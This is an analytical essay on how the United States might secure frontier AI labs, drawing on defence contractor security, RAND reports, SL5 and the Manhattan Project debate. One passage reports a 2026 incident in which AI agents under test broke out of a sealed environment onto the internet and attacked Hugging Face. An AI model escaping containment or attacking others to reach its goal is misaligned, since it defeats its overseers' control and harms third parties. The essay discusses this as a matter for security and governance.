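The Pentagon reviewed its contractor programme after the FBI arrested James Harper in 1983 over secrets taken from another company. The Department of Defense Industrial Security Review Committee's *Analysis of the Effectiveness of the Department of Defense Industrial Security Program* (1984) gave Boyce's case only a page, because the CIA's contract with TRW lay outside that programme. But it found conditions in which a spy like him could have succeeded. Nearly 14,000 cleared sites held about 16 million classified documents, and more than a million of their employees had clearances. Fewer than 200 inspectors covered these sites, or about 70 sites each.

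General Richard Stilwell, who had been in charge of the programme, told the same Senate hearings that companies had a strong incentive to get clearances for as many employees as possible. A company short of cleared staff could lose the next contract to a competitor. The resulting applications left investigators less time to recheck people who already had access. Stilwell estimated that 279,000 people with access to the most sensitive material were due for a new check, while the Pentagon could manage 40,000 a year. U.S. News & World Report's *Pentagon's Porous Security Shield* (1985) described William Bell, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft who became a spy. Bell's clearance was 28 years old, and he told Senate investigators that a new check would have revealed his money troubles.

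Some remedies were inexpensive, such as interviewing applicants, which nobody had done with Boyce. In a 1981 test, investigators who questioned applicants directly found almost three times as much damaging information as those who didn't. The committee recommended controls on after-hours access and copying machines, as well as a hotline for reporting security problems, which Boyce told the senators would have made him think twice. It also proposed a trial of full-time inspectors at the most complex or sensitive sites.

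### What RAND learned from seven industries

The contractor programme is one of seven American security regimes that Mitch and colleagues compared in their 2025 RAND report on governing AI security. The others cover fields such as nuclear power, electricity, chemicals, health records and payment cards. They identify four things a regime needs to get companies to comply: a capable lead body, clear security requirements, a way to verify that companies meet them, and meaningful penalties or rewards.

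Most of the failures RAND describes come from weak leadership or verification. The number of investigators at the health department fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and data breaches rose. For years the Pentagon let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found companies without basic measures such as multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an outside assessment. Some electricity companies ignored voluntary standards until Congress made them enforceable in 2005. The rules for chemical plants lapsed in 2023, when their legal authority expired.

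The regimes also differ in how much they prescribe. The contractor programme sets detailed procedures. One security manager told RAND that these were easier to follow because they left little to interpret. Other interviewees found such rules too rigid, or thought they encouraged companies to tick boxes. Rules that set only a goal, such as preventing theft, adapt better to different workplaces, but inspectors then have to judge whether each company's plan is good enough.

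Mitch and colleagues then set out four options for AI labs.

| Option | How it would work | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | Congress creates an institute that inspects developers of high-risk models and can fine them or suspend operations | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Labs that want federal agencies as customers must pass an outside audit | Medium | Medium | Medium |
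| Industry certification | An industry body sets standards, and labs choose whether to join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Labs choose their own measures and can get intelligence, test attacks and staff vetting from the government | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are RAND's judgement. The report could not establish which of the existing regimes gives the best security, because too little is publicly known about how well companies in them are protected. The team also interviewed relatively few current lab employees.

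Only the first option would cover a lab that doesn't want the government as a customer, and it is the most likely to require protection against foreign states. But its high security rating assumes that inspectors are competent. In the 1970s the government already had detailed security rules for contractors and prison sentences for employees who spied, and Boyce spied anyway. A new institute in the Commerce Department would need far more experts than the department employs in its small unit for testing AI models.

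### Bringing an AI lab under the rules

The contractor programme protects government secrets that companies hold. A lab's model weights belong to the lab, so a clearance alone would not oblige the lab to guard them better. The government would have to add that duty to a contract, or Congress would have to impose it by law.

A clearance could still help a lab learn about threats. The 1993 order, as amended in 2015, lets the Department of Homeland Security clear companies that take part in a designated programme to protect critical infrastructure. If the department set up such a programme for AI, a lab could receive classified warnings without first winning a defence contract.

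President Trump's June order does not require labs to protect their model weights. If Congress wanted to require this, it could take much of the detail from two non-binding 2026 documents, the SL5 standard and RAND's report on algorithmic insights.

Tschirhart and Stockton describe what SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, might mean for a government-backed AI project. The project would have to resist organisations with more than a thousand hackers, spies and other specialists pursuing several lines of attack for years. The model weights would sit in purpose-built data centres with thick walls, armed guards and no connection to outside networks. Staff would leave phones and fitness trackers outside. Engineers would have to check that nobody had tampered with the hardware before it arrived.

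Employees would face long background checks, perhaps with polygraph tests, and continuous monitoring afterwards. Two people would have to approve any risky action, a rule the NSA introduced after Edward Snowden's leaks. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a start-up rather than move to rural North Dakota.

Nationality would be an even bigger problem. With few exceptions, only American citizens can hold a clearance. Nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, judging by where they took their first degree, though the share in American labs may be lower. Even so, applying the contractor rules to a whole lab would exclude many of the people who build its models, much as the June order would have done if Anthropic had kept the models running.

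Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on model weights, says SL5 does not require this, because the strictest rules would apply only to the small groups who need to read the full weights. That would let foreign researchers keep doing much of the other work, but it would also make the training recipe harder to protect, because researchers outside those groups may know it.

A small, isolated group also needs outside supervision. The isolation of the group in TRW's vault helped Boyce steal secrets. A lab's managers and the government would both need cleared staff who could enter the secure area without warning, and computer logs that the group could not alter. Without these, stricter isolation could make an insider's theft harder to notice.

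The contractor rules also depend on secret systems changing slowly enough for officials to approve each change. An aircraft maker can wait for permission to connect a new computer, but an AI lab may change its training code many times a day, and waiting for approval each time would stop the work. The government could instead set a required result, for example that no single employee can copy the weights out of the data centre, and let the lab change its systems freely as long as it meets this requirement. Government inspectors would then have to understand those systems well enough to test whether it does.

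Defence contractors' security rules are hardest to apply to the way an AI lab sells its product. TRW did not have to let the public send questions to the black vault, but a lab has to let customers send them to its model. Nevo says that nobody yet has a reliable way to stop attackers from extracting a model's weights through that connection. Researchers have already recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by querying it. A lab could keep its newest model offline while it develops defences, but it would lose income in the meantime.

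Workers would need protection too. A researcher who was refused a clearance would have the hearing rights in the 1960 order that followed Greene's case, with the same exceptions for secret evidence. But those rights apply only to the government's decision. If a lab moved someone to less interesting work because it expected a refusal, the order would not require it to explain why.

There are very few frontier AI labs, which gives them an advantage over the defence industry of 1984, when the Pentagon could not put a full-time inspector in each of 14,000 sites. It could now post a team in every American frontier lab with a fraction of the staff it had then, provided it could find enough people who understood the technology.

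## How writers on AI argue from these precedents

The contractor rules would leave AI labs in private hands. Some writers think the United States should go further and run frontier AI development as a state project, or that it will end up doing so. Both they and their opponents draw on several precedents at once, or on a pattern they see in the history of technology.

### The case for a state project

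Leopold Aschenbrenner published the best-known argument in June 2024, a few months after OpenAI dismissed him. He had criticised the company's security in an internal memo, and it accused him of leaking. His long essay, *Situational Awareness*, is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which he expected by about 2030. The chapter *IV. The Project* argues roughly as follows:

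1. Superintelligence would decide wars, so controlling it would be like controlling a nuclear arsenal.
2. A private company cannot keep its model weights and algorithmic insights from Chinese intelligence without the government's help.
3. Governments take charge of a technology once its military importance becomes obvious, as the United States did with the atomic bomb (a premise from history).
4. Democratic governments have a tested chain of command for such weapons, and companies don't (also from history).

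He concludes that the US government will end up in charge of superintelligence and should start early.

Aschenbrenner presents a state AI project mainly as a prediction, and expects it to be under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028. He says it need not mean nationalisation, since the labs might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon as Boeing does. He also cites Boeing in response to the worry that a state project would take over civilian AI, because the company built bombers for the military and then used the technology in its 707 airliner. For allies he suggests something like the Quebec Agreement, although that agreement did little for Britain after the war.

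His evidence that governments take charge comes mostly from the atomic bomb. The US government gave Fermi only $6,000 at first, ignored the British report for months, and then launched an enormous effort in December 1941, but that was also the month the United States entered the war. In the 1970s the NSA understood the military importance of public-key cryptography just as well but failed to get control of it.

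An earlier chapter of *Situational Awareness* uses the graphite episode of 1940 to argue that secrecy can decide a race. Fermi withheld his measurement, the Germans never corrected their own faulty one, and Aschenbrenner thinks the mistake doomed their bomb project. He leaves out the correct Soviet measurement published that year. German leaders also decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war, so a correct measurement might not have changed much.

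In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked how the essay's forecasts stood in May 2026. Most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course. But the labs had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and export controls had loosened. So far, Aschenbrenner's forecasts have been much more accurate about AI than about the government, though some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later.

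The idea of a state project gained official backing in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). MeriTalk reports that the commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. The commissioners approved the report unanimously, according to *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024).

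The commission argued that the United States should race for AGI because China is competing for it and whoever gets it first will gain a great advantage. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, supplied the historical premise that countries which exploit rapid technological change first have often shifted the balance of power. If he is right, the United States has a reason to move early, but not necessarily a reason for the state to run the project. Britain, for example, industrialised first, mostly through private firms. A month before the commission reported, Poneman (2024) pointed out in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that AI's main developers, intellectual property and investment were all in the private sector, unlike those of the Manhattan Project.

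US officials have adopted the Manhattan Project's name more readily than its model. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for beating China, and a preference for light regulation. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The administration later used similar language for its Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to scientific research. CAFE objects that the original project built a bomb the government owned, for a war Congress had declared, whereas Genesis relies on private partners and has not settled the commercial terms.

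Harris and Harris (2025), in *America’s Superintelligence Project*, worked out what a state project would require. They wrote the report for their company, Gladstone AI, after a year of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, former state hackers and data centre builders. They believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, that the labs’ data centres depend on Chinese parts, and that superintelligence may be impossible to control. They conclude that a national project would need a new data centre, with security designed in from the start, and close links to intelligence operations that disrupt rival projects. They want the security weaknesses fixed even if the government never launches one.

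Much of the evidence for the first premise comes from people the report does not name. One researcher described a running joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. There may be that much spying, but outsiders can't check. The report also argues that China may know more about a lab's progress than the US government does, since American agencies aren't allowed to spy on American companies. That is a good reason to make labs tell the government more, which they could do while remaining private companies.

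In the Gladstone design, Harris and Harris draw on history mainly for oversight. They want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no one person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. This is an odd model for that purpose, because an American president can order a nuclear strike alone, as Gibbons points out in War on the Rocks (September 2026).

### Control without ownership

Supporters of a middle position, which they have called soft nationalization since 2024, argue that the government will gradually increase its control over the labs without taking them over. As new dangers appear, it could vet a lab's staff, restrict its customers, delay a release, limit its computing power, put officials in charge of some decisions, or buy shares. Full ownership would be a last resort, partly because companies such as Google and Microsoft are worth trillions of dollars and have built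 AI into the rest of their business. Taking over even their AI divisions would cause major legal and political fights.

Critics reply that a government frightened enough by superintelligence would find a way around legal limits. That is probably true, but officials would probably try less intrusive measures first, and whether they went further would depend partly on how well those worked.

The events of 2026 look more like soft nationalization than a new Manhattan Project. The Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market without owning a share of the company, and labs now give officials early access to new models. Leicht, in *Locked Down* (August 2026), expects this pattern to continue. In his account, a restriction usually begins as an overreaction, and the government withdraws part of it after protests but keeps the rest.

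The government used several of the same tools on cryptographers in the 1970s: secrecy orders, research grants and export rules. In both periods it used them mostly to control who could publish or use something, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted the state involved chiefly to stop theft.

### Technologies that stayed private

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* answers Aschenbrenner with other precedents. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, yet the American government mostly buys these like any other customer. It protects the last few steps of production, such as the plans for a stealth bomber, but leaves the factory's power station alone. On this view, AI is an ingredient that becomes a weapon only when combined with secret data and special tools, so the state can guard the data and tools and leave the labs in private hands.

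Someone at an AI start-up replied to the essay that a few engineers there had built effective tools around a model in a few months, and that China could copy such tools just as quickly. The expensive steps are making the chips and training the model, so a government would want to protect those.

An incident in July 2026 supports the reply. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents in a sealed environment, on a task its designers believed to be impossible. Without anyone having combined them with military secrets, the agents found a way onto the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get the information they needed. Electricity doesn't do that, and a model that can is closer to a finished weapon than the essay assumes. The comparison with electricity still works for the many less capable models, and it is a fair reason not to treat the whole industry as if it made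 bombs.

### Secrecy and outside checks

A secret project would also have fewer people looking for its mistakes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, raised this objection to secret AGI development in 2025. Leicht gives the example of the attack on Hugging Face, after which two independent groups, Redwood Research and METR, examined what had gone wrong. Leicht thinks many people would have felt much worse if an ill-equipped and overconfident intelligence agency had run the investigation instead.

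In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes ways to make centralised AI development less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the government should centralise it. A board of technical experts, with powers set by Congress, could block the training of a new model. Staff could halt work in an emergency. A researcher who thought a model unsafe could object anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve the objection. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

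These measures would help, but they all depend on insiders. The head of the American uranium committee kept the British report of 1941 from his own scientists, and people who have not seen the evidence cannot make use of a dissent channel. The board would need the right to look at any of the project's work, and it should include some people whose careers do not depend on the project.

Aschenbrenner admits that he isn't confident a government project would handle safety well, but argues that competing start-ups would do worse because each has a commercial reason to hurry. However, competitors can expose one another's mistakes, and a merged project would lose that check.

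### Races against nobody

Fear of a German bomb led physicists to press Roosevelt to act, and it kept many of them working. Germany had no comparable project after 1942. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left when he learned this in late 1944, and had to keep his reasons from his colleagues.

The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. In November 1957 a panel advising President Eisenhower warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, and secret forecasts predicted that it would have hundreds by the early 1960s. A new intelligence estimate in 1961 put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. Officials classified that estimate above Top Secret. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who had spent years planning for a surprise attack, later wrote that it demolished the basis of his work.

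Some critics of an AI race conclude that secrecy lets mistaken beliefs about a rival's progress persist. The missile gap is good evidence for this, because analysts without access to the new estimate could not correct their assumptions. The Manhattan Project is weaker evidence, because other scientists at Los Alamos knew roughly what Rotblat knew and stayed. The project's momentum probably mattered more than its secrecy.

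Defenders of a state project can point out that governments also underestimate their rivals. Many American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade or more to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. Nobody could have known in 1939 that Germany would give up on building one, and waiting to find out might have been reckless.

The AI race is easier to measure than either of these, at least for now. Chinese companies publish many of their models, so anyone can test how far behind they are. It is much harder to tell whether the Chinese government is racing for superintelligence. Harris and Harris cite the infrastructure investment it has announced, around a quarter of a trillion dollars adjusted for purchasing power, as a possible first move. But a country would also need data centres to run ordinary commercial AI. If both governments moved their best work into secret projects,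 each would lose its most reliable evidence about the other.

### Mass-market products and the power to control them

Gibbons accepts that advanced AI may be as dangerous as nuclear weapons but thinks the comparison fails because the two are distributed differently. The American military has always tried to keep anyone else from getting its warheads, whereas an AI company makes money by getting its models to as many people as possible. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality, so a government could not simply divide countries into those that have AI and those that don't.

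Aschenbrenner replies that civilian uses can come later, as nuclear power did. American companies waited until 1954 for access to secret reactor data, nine years after the first bomb. An AI lab that lost its customers for nine years would go bankrupt unless the state paid for everything, so following the nuclear precedent would take far more public money than the government has offered. The objection does not rule out strict regulation, though, and Gibbons wants binding rules for every developer and, if necessary, delays before the public gets the most capable models.

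The remaining dispute is over who should hold power over advanced AI. Aschenbrenner thinks letting chief executives command something like a nuclear arsenal would be far more radical than letting the government do it. Gibbons partly agrees, because voters choose a president, Congress can impeach one, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while the head of a lab answers mainly to investors.

Leicht worries about what happens after the government takes control of AI. He argues that modern states have nearly always absorbed powerful technologies, and that encryption was an exception only because it was so hard to control. He thinks AI is much easier to control because it depends on huge data centres, nervous investors and official goodwill. The government could also use the best models to monitor chips and rival developers, so its control might last. Leicht therefore disagrees with those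 who infer from encryption in the 1990s that controls on AI must fail.

He also concedes that the security case is "too good on the substance" to defeat directly. He would rather divide the power by keeping a role for civilian agencies beside the intelligence services, having Congress pass at least a minimal law soon, and making independent evaluators good enough that officials need them. The earlier cases support his concern about Congress. Roosevelt, for example, hid the Quebec Agreement from it. Aschenbrenner knows that Congress was uninformed about the Manhattan Project and suggests that the Senate should confirm an AI project's leaders. Confirmation would give senators a say in who leads the project, but it would not keep them informed about what the project did afterwards.

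### How writers choose their precedents

In a June 2026 leader, which The Straits Times also ran as *AI has granted America vast new powers*, The Economist considered the nuclear break with Britain, the encryption controls and the F-22, a fighter that the United States kept for itself while selling allies the F-35. It argued that control depends on the nature of a technology and on whether rivals can develop it themselves. It predicted that the best AI models would be reserved for America, the next best for allies and a weakened version for everyone else.

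*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, made a similar comparison more systematically. Its main results fit in a small table, where the genetic engineering entries describe the field in the 1970s.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
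| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer concludes that nuclear rules would suit AI if it is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that governments can track. If AI poses little risk, he thinks the private bodies that set internet standards would be a better model. He is most cautious about AI that is dangerous but cheap. The NSA saw encryption as dangerous and cheap, and controls on it harmed American business and trust in the agency without stopping determined users.

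Genetic engineering is the one case in which researchers restrained themselves. In the 1970s biologists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they agreed on safety rules at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, and laboratories everywhere observed the pause. The pause worked in a small field whose members agreed about the danger. By 2018 that agreement had weakened, and a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, which violated his country's regulations.

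Frontier AI can move from one column of Vermeer's table to another. A model in its owner's data centre has much in common with nuclear technology, but once its weights are stolen or published, it is more like encryption. Which precedent applies therefore depends partly on how well the lab protects the weights.

The nuclear comparison has attracted by far the most scholarship. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use it, including histories of the bomb by Ord and Grace. The works cover the technology's early development, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz accepts the usual criticisms of the analogy, such as that AI is software, that companies lead its development and that there is no consensus on its risks. But she finds that many authors' arguments don't depend on the two technologies being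 alike. These authors borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from policies that failed, or use old proposals to show that a radical idea was once respectable.

In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe published a study of the plans for international control of atomic energy between 1944 and 1951. Under the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946, countries would have handed all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. Governments took the idea seriously because the bomb had shocked them, but the plan failed amid Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, political manoeuvring in Washington and too much secrecy. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's own deliberations as well as the trust that cooperation needs. They also warn that they are reasoning from a single case and that the historical record may be biased.

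Hatz's selection of sources weakens her defence of the analogy. She included only works that drew on a nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, and excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with such a case. Most of the writers she reviewed had therefore already decided that the comparison was worth making, so it is not surprising that they found uses for it.

Selection bias affects nearly every argument from famous precedents. Suppose a government starts ten secret crash projects and three succeed. If films and biographies cover only those three, anyone who reasons from the well-known cases will think such projects always work. People who want a state AI project cite Los Alamos but rarely cite the Livermore laboratory's laser fusion programme, which was also secret, state-run and full of able physicists. That programme took about sixty years to get more energy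 out of a fuel pellet than its lasers put in. Germany's wartime uranium project was also secret and state-run, and it never produced a bomb.

The bias can also work in the opposite direction. A secret that is never revealed can't become a precedent, so the known cases may make secrecy look leakier than it is. A historian of wartime secrets in 1970 could have written about the atomic spies but would have found almost nothing on Bletchley Park, because its staff were still keeping quiet. But uncaught spies are also missing from the record, so the errors don't necessarily cancel out.

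A fairer test would choose the cases before looking at how they ended. Someone could list every large secret research programme that the American government began in, say, the 1950s, and count how many met their goals, ran late or lost their main secrets to a rival. Many of the files are now public. These programmes also predate advanced AI, but together they would give a better idea of the odds than the Manhattan Project can.
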